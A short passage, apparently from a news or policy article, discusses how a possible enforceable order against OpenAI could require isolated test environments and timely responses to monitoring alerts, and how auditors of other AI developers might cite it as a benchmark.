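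Those changes could matter most to auditors. An order would have to be specific to be enforceable. It could, for example, require OpenAI to cut test environments off from the internet or have staff respond to monitoring alerts within a set time. The order would bind only OpenAI, and a settlement might contain weaker terms than a judge would impose. But auditors of other developers could cite the order or a settlement as a benchmark that the company being audited did not write.
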